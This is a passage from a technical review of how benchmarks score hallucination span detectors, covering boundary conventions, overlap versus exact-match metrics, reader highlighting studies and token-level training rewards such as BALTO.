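To build SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane converted six datasets to one format, with a question, the evidence, an answer and the gold spans. They used GPT-5 to retrieve evidence for the datasets that lacked it. They then ran seven detectors on the 6,461 texts, which cover six tasks. Two of the detectors, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge only whole sentences, and their average sentence-level F1 scores are 0.632 and 0.595. The other five mark words, and the table gives their word-level F1, with a sentence-level average in the last column.

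| Detector | Open questions | Questions about a document | Data descriptions | Biographies | Summaries | Translations | Average | Sentence average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.482 | 0.638 |
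| FAVA | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA's English classifier | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.484 |

RAGTruth's own model has the best average, but the RAGTruth dataset supplies all the texts for two tasks and a quarter of the summaries. GPT-5-mini leads on the three tasks with no RAGTruth texts, and its scores vary least across tasks.

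In their error analysis, Huang and Lane found that 7,542 of the 10,066 gold spans (74.9 percent) overlapped with at least one GPT-5-mini prediction. They report that, on average, predictions longer than the gold span were 23 words too long and shorter ones were 31 words too short.

Those lengths are hard to reconcile with the rest of the benchmark. Its gold spans average fewer than seven words, and a prediction can be 31 words too short only if the gold span is longer than 31 words. Nearly a third of the texts are summaries that average 20.5 words, so a prediction in them could hardly be 23 words too long. A few very long spans may dominate the averages, or the lengths may be in characters rather than words, which would make the typical boundary error about four or five words.

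The 74.9 percent is any-overlap recall, which does not count false alarms and favours long predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a translated patent, GPT-5-mini marked half of the annotated words, but only 4 percent of the words it marked were annotated. PsiloQA's classifier would score very well on this measure for the biographies, where it marked 99 percent of the hallucinated words, but its precision there was 0.24, roughly what it would get by marking every word.

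The 2,524 missed spans are uncertain as well, because GPT-5.4 attributed 64 percent of them to labelling errors by the human annotators. It classified most of the rest as overgeneralizations (14 percent), unsupported details (11 percent) and facts attached to the wrong person or source (7 percent). If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 gold spans shouldn't count, and GPT-5-mini's predictions overlapped 89 percent of the remaining gold spans.

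I would not rely on that figure, because no person checked GPT-5.4's classification, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the detector and may share its weaknesses. It also reviewed only the missed spans, so a bad annotation still counts as a success if GPT-5-mini happened to mark any part of it. The "labelling error" category includes stray fragments of errors that the detector had marked with a different boundary, so some of the missed spans are also boundary disagreements.

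### Exact and overlapping matches in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports both exact-match and any-overlap F1, which lets readers separate boundary errors from other mistakes. For this benchmark, a language model rewrote sentences in human-written reviews of machine-learning papers so that they no longer agreed with the paper under review, for example by changing the year of a citation. Detectors then had to locate the resulting errors.

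| Detector | Any-overlap F1 | Exact-match F1 | Lost to missed or false regions | Lost to boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Missed or false regions lowered GPT-5.2's score more than three times as much as wrong boundaries did. About 20 percent of the spans it matched had a wrong boundary (0.12/0.58). For Qwen3-32B, that share was 40 percent with only a prompt and about 4 percent after fine-tuning.

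Lin and colleagues' appendices suggest that the gold spans are whole sentences, although they interpret the difference between the two scores as trouble with "precise token boundaries". In the prompt for inserting errors, they tell the model to return the complete modified sentence, and their program stores that sentence without recording which words changed. In the localization prompt, they name a type of error and ask for exactly one sentence that contains it. They never say explicitly that the gold spans are sentences, but it is hard to see what else they could be.

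If so, exact match tests something much easier than finding a wrong phrase. Had the Curie sentence been part of a review, the gold span would be all 82 characters, with a full stop marking its end. A detector that returned only "1913" would get credit for overlap but not for an exact match, although its answer is more useful. Some of the boundary errors in the table could be like this, and others could come from badly copied sentences. The fine-tuned model's 0.86 shows that it can pick out and reproduce the right sentence, but not whether it could find the wrong word inside it.

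### More than one defensible boundary

The simplest explanation for boundary errors is that the gold boundary is only one of several reasonable choices. To illustrate this, Belikova and Rykov score a single prediction against annotations at the character, word, entity and sentence levels, and get scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

Written guidelines can contradict one another directly. Two benchmarks for errors in text about images, *HalluWord* (2026) and the one that Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, describe, have quite different rules:

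| Error in the description | *HalluWord* | *HalLoc* |
|---|---|---|
| "white shelf", but the shelf is brown | "white" | "white" and "shelf" |
| "white shelf", but there is no shelf | "shelf" at least | "shelf" only |
| "man holding an apple", but the apple is on a table | "holding" | "man", "holding" and "apple" |

*HalluWord* tells annotators to mark only the smallest word that carries the error, while Park and colleagues mark every part of a false attribute or relation. In "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie", *HalluWord*'s rule would mark the verb phrase, and Park and colleagues' rule would also mark both names. A detector that followed *HalluWord*'s rule perfectly but was scored under Park and colleagues' rule would get a word-level F1 of 0.67 for the brown shelf and 0.5 for the apple. Its exact-match score for the shelf would be 0.

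A detector can't infer such rules from the facts. Even complete information about the shelf may not determine whether it should mark one word or two. A shared rule doesn't guarantee agreement either, since Mu-SHROOM's annotators had an exact-match score of only 0.288 against the majority of their colleagues.

SHAM-Bench contains a useful, probably unintended test of this explanation. Besides their handwritten prompt, Huang and Lane tried prompts that a program had optimized on a few examples. With GPT-5-mini, the new prompts barely changed the sentence-level scores but did change how much text the model marked:

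| Texts | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Word-level F1 | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM answers | handwritten | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.642 | 0.944 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | optimized | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.520 | 0.943 |
| Biographies | handwritten | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.525 | 0.784 |
| Biographies | optimized | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.476 | 0.787 |
| Summaries by older systems | handwritten | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.514 | 0.885 |
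| Summaries by older systems | optimized | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.554 | 0.878 |

In all three cases recall rose and precision fell, so the model was marking more words in much the same sentences. This lowered F1 on the biographies and on Mu-SHROOM, whose guidelines require marking the minimum number of characters. It raised F1 on the summaries, where nearly half of the words are hallucinated. The biographies are the best evidence, because the other texts are so short that almost any detector picks the right sentence. These averages don't show whether the extra words are in wider spans or additional ones.

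Huang and Lane acknowledge that their benchmark mixes datasets with narrow and broad spans, but they expect the ranking of detectors to stay the same regardless. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since changing the prompt moved GPT-5-mini's score by up to 0.12, more than the difference between several of the detectors on many tasks.

### Judging a whole claim, then marking all of it

Detectors can mark spans that are too wide even when they and the annotators follow similar conventions. GPT-5-mini's prompt asked for spans as short as possible and included an example in which only "Berlin" is wrong in a sentence about the capital of France. Mu-SHROOM's annotators had a similar instruction, yet 45 percent of the text GPT-5-mini marked on Mu-SHROOM was outside the gold spans.

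Perhaps the model first classifies a statement as false and then marks it. It could classify "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" as false without identifying the year as the error. Claim checkers are built this way, and the UCSC team found that mapping false facts back to words was the unreliable step. A model that marks spans directly might do something similar internally, but its output alone can't show whether it does.

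One of Huang and Lane's examples fits this account. A source says about 55 percent of a university's undergraduates come from Mississippi. The summary says the student body "is 55% undergraduate", then gives a figure for students overall. GPT-5-mini marked all the words the annotators had marked, plus twice as many others.

If the explanation is right, a model that reasons before answering should mark less text that is correct, because it can first compare the parts of a claim with the evidence. Turning on GPT-5-mini's reasoning had about that effect on the biographies, where the model marked less text in roughly the same sentences. Word-level precision rose from 0.42 to 0.49, and recall fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64. Sentence-level scores hardly changed, with precision rising from 0.82 to 0.84 and recall from 0.77 to 0.78.

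The effect is less clear on data descriptions, where reasoning nearly doubled word-level precision, from 0.27 to 0.51, but also raised sentence-level precision from 0.37 to 0.58. Much of the word-level improvement must have come from flagging fewer correct sentences.

Judging whole claims also can't explain predictions that are too short. On FaithBench's summaries, GPT-5-mini had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of only 0.36. Some of the low recall comes from errors the model missed completely. But predictions will also be too short if the prompt asks for the shortest span and annotators have marked whole phrases, which is another conflict of conventions.

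### Habits from the training data

Fine-tuned detectors learn how much text to mark from their training data, and may mark a similar share in texts where that share is wrong. Huang and Lane compared the share of words that two detectors marked with the share in their training data. RAGTruth's model was trained on summaries with few hallucinated words, and it marked few words in other summaries even when they contained many errors. PsiloQA's classifier was trained on data in which 96 percent of the answers contain a hallucination, and it marked far too much in answers that were mostly correct.

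Detectors score much lower outside their training data. RAGTruth's model has an F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries, but 0.323 on FaithBench's and 0.357 on those by older systems. LettuceDetect, trained on the same annotations, scores 0.695, 0.307 and 0.559 on the same three sets. PsiloQA's classifier scores 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM and 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions.

These drops overstate the loss of skill, because much of the 0.835 probably comes from leaving error-free summaries unmarked. The same model's character-level score on RAGTruth's summaries is 0.386, close to its scores elsewhere, so it may not have become much worse at locating errors.

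FAVA's results need the same caution. Huang and Lane find it surprising that FAVA's word-level score is 0.235 on FAVABench, which comes from the same paper as FAVA, but 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries. They suggest that the summaries resemble FAVA's training format. A simpler possibility is that FAVA marks nothing in most of them. Its sentence-level score on the summaries is 0.773, nearly the same as its word-level score, as one would expect if it earned most of both scores by marking nothing in summaries that contain no hallucinations.

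Still, the frequency of errors in the training data can move a boundary. Suppose a token classifier gives well-calibrated probabilities, and only the overall share of hallucinated tokens differs between two sets of training data. Moving from the first set to the second changes the odds for every token by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a hallucinated token in the new data / odds in the old data)

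where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). In the earlier example of token probabilities, "in" scored 0.45, just under the threshold of 0.5. If the new data doubles the odds, "in" rises to 0.62 and the span becomes "in 1913". Going from 4 percent of tokens to 33 percent, about the difference between RAGTruth's answers and Mu-SHROOM's, multiplies the odds by almost 12. A probability of 0.10 for "Chemistry" then becomes 0.57, so that word is marked as well.

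*HalluScan* (2026) reports a related problem when whole answers are classified. Thresholds tuned on scientific questions, where 93 percent of the answers contained hallucinations, transferred well to another dataset with many errors. On commonsense questions, where only 2.5 percent of the answers contained hallucinations, F1 fell to 0.06, close to the 0.05 that flagging every answer would score.

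A user can correct this tendency by choosing a new threshold on a few texts of the right kind. A tendency to include the wrong words in a span is harder to fix, because no threshold will make a detector include "shelf" whenever "white" is wrong. SHAM-Bench can't separate the two tendencies, since its datasets differ in both guidelines and error rates. Separating them would require a set of texts that people had annotated twice, under different guidelines.

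### Scoring each token separately

Token classifiers such as LettuceDetect usually learn by minimizing a loss that adds up over tokens:

loss = −sum over tokens of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the annotators marked the token and 0 if they didn't, and p is the predicted probability. A mistake on "in" adds as much to the loss as an equally confident mistake on any other token, and getting both ends of a span right brings no extra reduction.

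This matters most when the labels are inconsistent. If annotators include the preposition before a wrong year in a share s of similar cases, the loss is smallest when the detector assigns the preposition a probability of s. When s is near 0.5, tiny differences between sentences determine whether "in" ends up inside the span. But no other training method could do much better at exact match here, because a detector that can't tell the cases apart can at best match the more common choice.

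Scoring tokens separately causes another problem when two repairs are equally good. A token classifier can then combine parts of both, as the majority vote did on "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie". A model that writes out a list of wrong phrases could keep to one repair.

If this were a major cause of boundary errors, list-writing models should do better within the sentences they select. RAGTruth's model and LettuceDetect can be roughly compared because both were trained on the same annotations.

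| RAGTruth texts | List-writing model's lead, word-level F1 | Lead, sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about documents | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Data descriptions | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Summaries | 0.140 | 0.132 |

The RAGTruth model's lead is almost as large when models are scored only on choosing the right sentence, so there is little sign that writing out phrases gives it better boundaries. The comparison is imperfect because the model is about 30 times larger and clean texts affect both columns. Word-level F1 also changes little when a span omits a preposition.

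Gupta and Buscaldi similarly found that adding a layer that scores whole label sequences made one classifier more precise about where spans begin, but the classifier also found fewer of these beginnings. I suspect that scoring tokens separately causes some ragged edges, such as marking only half the digits of a year, but fairly few of the larger boundary errors.

### Errors in copying and counting

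Some boundary errors come from how a model reports a span rather than from its judgement. A chatbot can't point at a word in its input, so it describes the location in text, and a program converts the description back into a span. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the methods into three families: tagging a copy of the whole text, giving numerical positions, and matching, where the model writes out the words of each span and a program searches for them. As already described, a model can alter the text when copying it or miscount positions, and matching is ambiguous when the same words appear more than once.

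Copying is especially risky in hallucination detection because language models tend to correct mistakes, including factual ones, as they copy. If asked to return the wrong part of the Curie sentence, a model might write "in 1911" instead of "in 1913". The search would then find nothing, even though the model had identified the error. A search that accepts near matches could find "in 1913", but it might also match the wrong passage.

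How often a model returns spans that don't appear in the original text depends on the model and the prompt. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding expressions of emotion in transcripts, reports the percentage of such spans, ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization. With one prompt, it was 16.3 percent for Phi-4-mini and 15.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. With the benchmark's "Highlight" prompts, it was 5 percent or less for all the models tested.

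Semin and colleagues prevent miscopying with a method called LogitMatch, which restricts the words a model can write:

1. The model writes freely until it is about to fill in the text of a span.
2. For the first token of the span, it can choose only from tokens that occur in the input.
3. After that, it can only continue with the text that comes next in the input or close the quotation.

LogitMatch guarantees that the span exists in the input text, but the model still chooses where the span starts and ends. If the input contains "1913" but not "1911", the model can't return "1911". But if "1913" is two tokens, the model can still close the quotation after "19".

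Semin and colleagues tested these methods on named entities, grammatical errors, translation errors and an artificial search task. Tagging was the most robust. LogitMatch eliminated the matching failures but scored about the same as ordinary matching, which suggests that miscopied spans were not the main source of error. None of the four tasks is hallucination detection, though detecting translation errors is close, and models may be more likely to correct a false date than a misspelled name when copying a span.

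Most of these failures also wouldn't produce a span that overlaps the error but starts too early. When a program can't find a string, it misses the span, and when it matches the string to the wrong occurrence, it also adds a false alarm.

Mismatched counting conventions do produce such spans. The year in the Curie sentence is [43, 46] if the count starts at 1 and includes the last character. Many programming languages start at 0 and exclude the end position, which gives 42 and 46. A program that reads the first pair by the second convention marks "913". The IoU is 0.75, so the average score looks respectable, but exact match is 0 for every span in the dataset. Unlike a disagreement about annotation conventions, this fault shifts every span in the same way, so printing a few predictions next to the text is enough to find it.

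### What improvements from fine-tuning show

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's exact-match score in HalluPeer from 0.30 to 0.86. This supports the idea that prompted models lack information about what the dataset counts as a span. They may handle the facts correctly but need thousands of examples to learn the convention. The result is also evidence against the idea that scoring tokens separately is a serious obstacle, because fine-tuning also sums a loss over individual tokens, those of the written answer.

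Better conversion could account for part of the improvement, since fine-tuning also teaches a model to copy sentences exactly and keep to the output format. Any-overlap F1 rose by 0.40, which suggests that most of the gain came from picking the right sentence rather than from placing boundaries more accurately.

As with other inserted errors, a single procedure produced all the training labels, so a model can learn to reproduce their boundaries almost perfectly. Less consistent human annotations would lower the highest exact-match score it could reach. The model reached 0.86 by learning a consistent rule, which was probably just to return the whole sentence.

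The detector may also have learned to recognize the insertion process. All the original sentences come from human reviewers and all the false ones from a language model, so the false ones might stand out by their style. Lin and colleagues tested this by using two other models to insert the errors. Exact-match F1 stayed between 0.81 and 0.92, and a detector trained on reviews from one conference worked about as well on reviews from the other. The detector therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but it could still rely on something all three models have in common.

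Their quality check may also accept gold spans that aren't errors. After each edit, a model checks that the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, but not that the paper fails to support the new sentence.

To test whether the training carried over to real mistakes, two experts read 1,161 authentic reviews and found hallucinations in 20. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20, but also wrongly flagged 252 of the other 1,141. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, caught 17 and wrongly flagged 3. The test scored only whether each review was flagged, so it doesn't show how accurately either model marks the boundaries of real errors.

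*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long image descriptions, suggests how large the difference between inserted and real errors can be. Annotators corrected descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro, and a text comparison recorded which words changed. Another model then inserted new errors into the corrected versions, and the researchers kept only those that a text-only model couldn't spot.

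| Detector | Token-level F1, inserted errors | Token-level F1, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Both sets take their boundaries from edits to the text, so a difference in annotation convention is unlikely to explain the drop. About 37 percent of the real descriptions contain no error, which could lower the scores, depending on how the average treats them, but not by this much. Gemini 3 Pro was also checking its own mistakes, which might have lowered its score, but GPT-5.4 did no better. The detectors ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.856), so inserted errors may still be useful for comparing detectors.

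These models were not fine-tuned on the benchmark, and the drop mostly reflects errors they didn't find. Researchers could test how much of the boundary problem comes from unclear conventions by having people label the same real errors under both the smallest-phrase rule and the whole-claim rule, then fine-tuning the same model separately on each set of labels. If its boundaries became accurate under both rules, the prompted model had mainly lacked the rule. If they improved only for whole claims, the model more likely can't tell which part of a false claim is wrong.

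## How exact boundaries must be for correction, highlighting and training

The effect of a boundary error depends on how the span is used. A program may delete or replace the marked words, a reader may check them, or a training algorithm may make a model less likely to write them again. Marking "in 1913" instead of "1913" can ruin a correction, but a reader checking the date would barely notice the extra word.

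### Correcting the marked words

Boundaries matter most when a program can change only the words inside the span:

| Marked words | Result of deleting them | Result of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| "1913" | "in Chemistry in for discovering" | correct, if the new text is "1911" |
| "in 1913" | a true sentence without a date | correct, if the new text is "in 1911" |
| the first nine words | "for discovering polonium and radium" | correct, but eight sound words have to survive the rewrite |
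| "13" | "in 19 for discovering" | correct with "11", but "1911" gives "191911" |

Only one of the four spans, "in 1913", is safe to delete, and it counts as a boundary error if the gold span is "1913". Correcting a span that is too short can also leave the sentence false. Suppose a detector marks only "Irène Joliot-Curie" in "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie". Marie was Irène's mother, so the program replaces the marked name with hers, which produces "Marie Curie gave birth to Marie Curie".

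A benchmark from November 2026, HaluCheck, tests detection, localization and correction together. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, describe how they had language models alter facts in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, in English and Chinese. (Another part of the benchmark covers AI agents.) They then gave 14 models the altered and unaltered texts, normally without evidence, and asked each model to copy out any wrong words and supply the right ones. These are some of the English results:

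| Model | Accuracy on whole texts | Span F1 | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.73 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.60 | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 0.43 | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 0.38 | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.25 | 15.0% |

The correction rate is measured only on the spans that a model located correctly. Averaged over the models, span recall was 41.5 percent and the correction rate was 47.1 percent. Multiplying the two suggests that the models found and repaired about a fifth of the inserted errors.

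The correction rate also doesn't count changes to text that was already correct. Average span precision was 34.9 percent, so nearly two thirds of the passages the models marked didn't match an inserted error. A program that applied every suggestion would make almost two unnecessary edits for each real error it touched. Each model's rate covers a different set of errors, so a weak model that finds only the obvious ones might look better at correcting than it is.

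HaluCheck doesn't measure the harm caused by wrong boundaries. A language model judges whether a predicted span refers to the same error as a gold span, and an alternative scoring program accepts any overlap. A model could mark "in 1913", suggest "1911" and get full credit, even though replacing the span with the suggestion would drop the word "in" and give "in Chemistry 1911 for discovering".

Surprisingly, the correction rate was highest, at 81.7 percent, for the errors meant to be most subtle. Many of these texts contain invented details, and the prompt tells models to delete those by leaving the correction empty, which is easier than supplying a correct fact such as a year.

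A corrector that sees the whole answer, as FAVA does, can work with much looser spans. For one of its comparison methods, *BALTO* gives a language model the answer, the evidence and a list of suspected errors. The model first checks whether each error is real. It then tries to change only a number, then a name, then a few neighbouring words, and deletes the sentence only as a last resort. With those instructions, marking "13", "in 1913" or the whole claim should lead to the same repair.

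A missed error is the worst failure for a corrector that can reject false alarms and adjust boundaries but isn't told to look for other errors. Any-overlap recall, reported with the number of false alarms, is a suitable measure for it. For a program that edits only inside the span, marking too much is worse than marking too little if the program deletes the span, because true content disappears without a trace, while a span that is too short usually leaves visibly broken text. Exact match suits such programs, but only if the annotators marked the text to delete or replace. It would be better still to check whether the corrected text has lost the error and kept the true claims.

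### Showing marks to a reader

If a claim about a prize gives the wrong year, a reader will check the year whether the highlight covers "in 1913" or only "13". Highlighting the whole claim still leads the reader to the error, but they may also check the winner and the field.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing span length, in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw a question, a source text and an answer containing errors, then rated several ways of marking the answer. Some designs marked individual terms, while others marked whole phrases, so that one wrong term lowered the score of the entire phrase. These designs roughly correspond to the smallest-phrase and containing-phrase conventions.

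The design most like a span detector's output highlighted only the text with low scores. Its average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| What the design marks | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.29 | 4.81 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| doubtful terms | 4.88 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
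| doubtful phrases | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.22 | 3.38 |

Highlighting terms worked slightly better in the first experiment and highlighting phrases in the second, so neither was clearly better. Phrases had a clearer advantage when the design coloured the whole answer, including the accurate parts. In the second experiment, that design scored 5.03 for ease with phrases and 4.23 with terms. One answer had 39 separately coloured terms, which Do and colleagues suspect overwhelmed people. When asked directly in the first experiment, 53 percent of people preferred phrases and 27 percent preferred terms.

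These are opinions about designs, and nobody measured how many errors the participants found or how long they took. Higher trust isn't necessarily good, since about half of the first answer was wrong.

Translation research has better evidence about what people do with marked errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, and the rest saw highlights produced by one of two automatic methods or based on other translators' edits. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as changed numbers and reversed statements.

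Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors, but they weren't consistently faster. Editing took longer when a larger share of the text was highlighted, which suggests that wide spans slow editing, although heavily marked passages may also have contained more errors. The study had only three translators per type of highlight in each language, and their speeds varied a lot.

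Sarti and colleagues consider recall a better guide to the quality of highlights than precision. For example, changing the Italian word for a male translator, "traduttore", to the feminine "traduttrice" alters only the ending, but highlighting the whole word is just as useful. The translators complained about false alarms and missed errors. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and some stopped relying on them after noticing unmarked errors. Even highlights based on other translators' edits seemed of little use to most of them, despite the improvement on planted errors.

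Marks can also mislead readers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. The paper's own experiment, with 5,151 people, tested labels on whole answers. The labels slightly changed people's impressions, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton et al., 2025) highlighted supporting facts instead of errors, which helped people recognize correct answers but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Unmarked errors in an otherwise well-marked text could similarly mislead readers.

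In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people highlighted whatever seemed doubtful in long answers, and they hesitated over how much text to mark. They marked single words, sentences and whole passages, and sometimes doubted the connection between two facts rather than either fact alone. Mei and colleagues built a tool that groups doubtful text into items to check, explains each doubt and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence cues did. An explanation such as "the source gives 1911" would probably help a reader of the Curie sentence more than moving the highlight by one word.

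None of these studies measured how highlight length affects the number of errors readers find. On the available evidence, missing an error is the worst failure, because readers may assume that unmarked text is correct. Highlighting too much is the next worst, because it wastes readers' time and teaches them to ignore the highlights. A highlight that covers only part of an error is nearly harmless. Any-overlap F1 therefore suits this use if it is reported with character-level precision, which would be low for a detector that highlights everything.

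*LLM Explainability* (Do) summarizes a follow-up study in which removing doubtful text, or replacing it with vaguer statements, could raise trust without making the answers seem worse. Boundaries matter as much for hiding text this way as for automatic deletion. Hiding only "in 1913" leaves a true sentence, but if the whole claim is hidden, the reader can't learn from the answer that the prize was real.

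### Training a model on the spans

Spans can also help train the model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning usually gives each answer one reward, so a wrong year lowers the probability of every word around it. On finance questions, *BALTO* found that an average of 2.8 percent of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, but 94.7 percent of groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination.

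BALTO (Balanced Token-level Policy Optimization) turns errors into a separate training signal for each token:

1. In a single call, a language model extracts the answer's claims, checks them against the evidence and copies out the shortest wrong segment of each false claim.
2. A program searches the answer for that segment. If an exact search fails, it ignores formatting marks, then spaces, then formatting, spaces and punctuation together.
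3. The program converts the character positions into tokens. It splits the answer into tokens again and checks that they match the ones the model originally wrote. If they don't, it decodes the original tokens one by one to find their positions.
4. If it isn't possible to isolate the wrong part, the whole claim counts as wrong.

Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, which makes the model less likely to produce it. If an answer has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets an advantage of N⁻/N⁺, so the advantages sum to zero. All other tokens get 0, including the correct words in a false claim.

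Suppose that every word of the Curie sentence is one token and that the supported claims cover its last four words:

| Words | Advantage per word if "1913" is wrong | Advantage per word if the whole claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" | 0 | −1 |
| "1913" | −1 | −1 |
| "for" | 0 | 0 |
| "discovering polonium and radium" | +0.25 | +2.25 |

With the wider span, training makes the model less likely to state that Curie won the prize at all. It also rewards the statement about her discoveries nine times as strongly, although that statement hasn't changed. Smaller boundary errors have subtler effects. Penalizing "in" makes the model less likely to give any year, which may be desirable if it is likely to get the year wrong. If the year is two tokens, penalizing only "13" is probably harmless, because "19" is also the start of "1911".

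*BALTO* directly compares span sizes, using Qwen3-8B on the finance questions. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers without a hallucination, and "informative" is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The last column is the product of the two.

| Training | Faithful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 100 (by definition) | 34.6 |
| One reward per answer, for its share of supported claims | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
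| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalizing whole false claims | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| BALTO, missing 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| BALTO, treating 20% of supported tokens as wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| BALTO, no reward for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |

Penalizing whole claims removes most of the benefit of training and makes answers less faithful and less informative. Identifying the exact wrong words adds only about 1 percent to the time of a training step, so there is little reason to penalize whole claims instead. Removing the reward for supported tokens lowers the combined score more than penalizing whole claims does, so the balance between rewards and penalties matters more than the boundaries.

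The two tests with faulty labels are harder to compare. *BALTO* concludes that labelling supported tokens as wrong does more damage than missing wrong ones. But wrong tokens are so rare that mislabelling 20 percent of the supported ones probably changes many times more labels than the other test does, so the experiment doesn't show which mistake is worse per token.

Another method, FSPO, uses wider units. According to *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), it starts with one advantage for the whole answer and reverses the sign for any sentence whose verdict disagrees with that advantage. *BALTO* tests a version of FSPO that applies this rule to claims instead of sentences. On the finance questions, this version was 59.4 percent faithful and 82.0 percent informative, for a combined score of 48.7. FSPO also distributes rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of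 span size.

BALTO had the highest faithfulness of the training methods on all three datasets, with both sizes of Qwen3. But with the smaller model, its answers contained fewer claims, which brought its combined score below the untrained model's on two of the datasets (37.3 against 57.1 on finance). The same language model supplied the training signal and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model accepts. On finance, DeepSeek-V3.2, an independent judge, rated BALTO's answers above those from training with a single reward per answer for the larger model, but not for the smaller one.

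People checked the labels on 90 answers. For claims that were false, 94.6 percent of the tokens marked as wrong were wrong, and the marks covered 89.8 percent of the wrong tokens. But only 81.3 percent of the claims judged false were false. Most unfair penalties therefore probably come from claims wrongly judged false rather than from misplaced boundaries.

For training, marking too much text looks like the worst error, although the evidence on span size comes from one model and one dataset, and nobody tested spans that were only one word too long. Missing an error does less harm if the model often makes similar mistakes, because other examples can still provide the correction. Token-level F0.5 is a reasonable measure because it weights precision more than recall. Exact match is too strict because it would count "13" and the whole claim as equally wrong.
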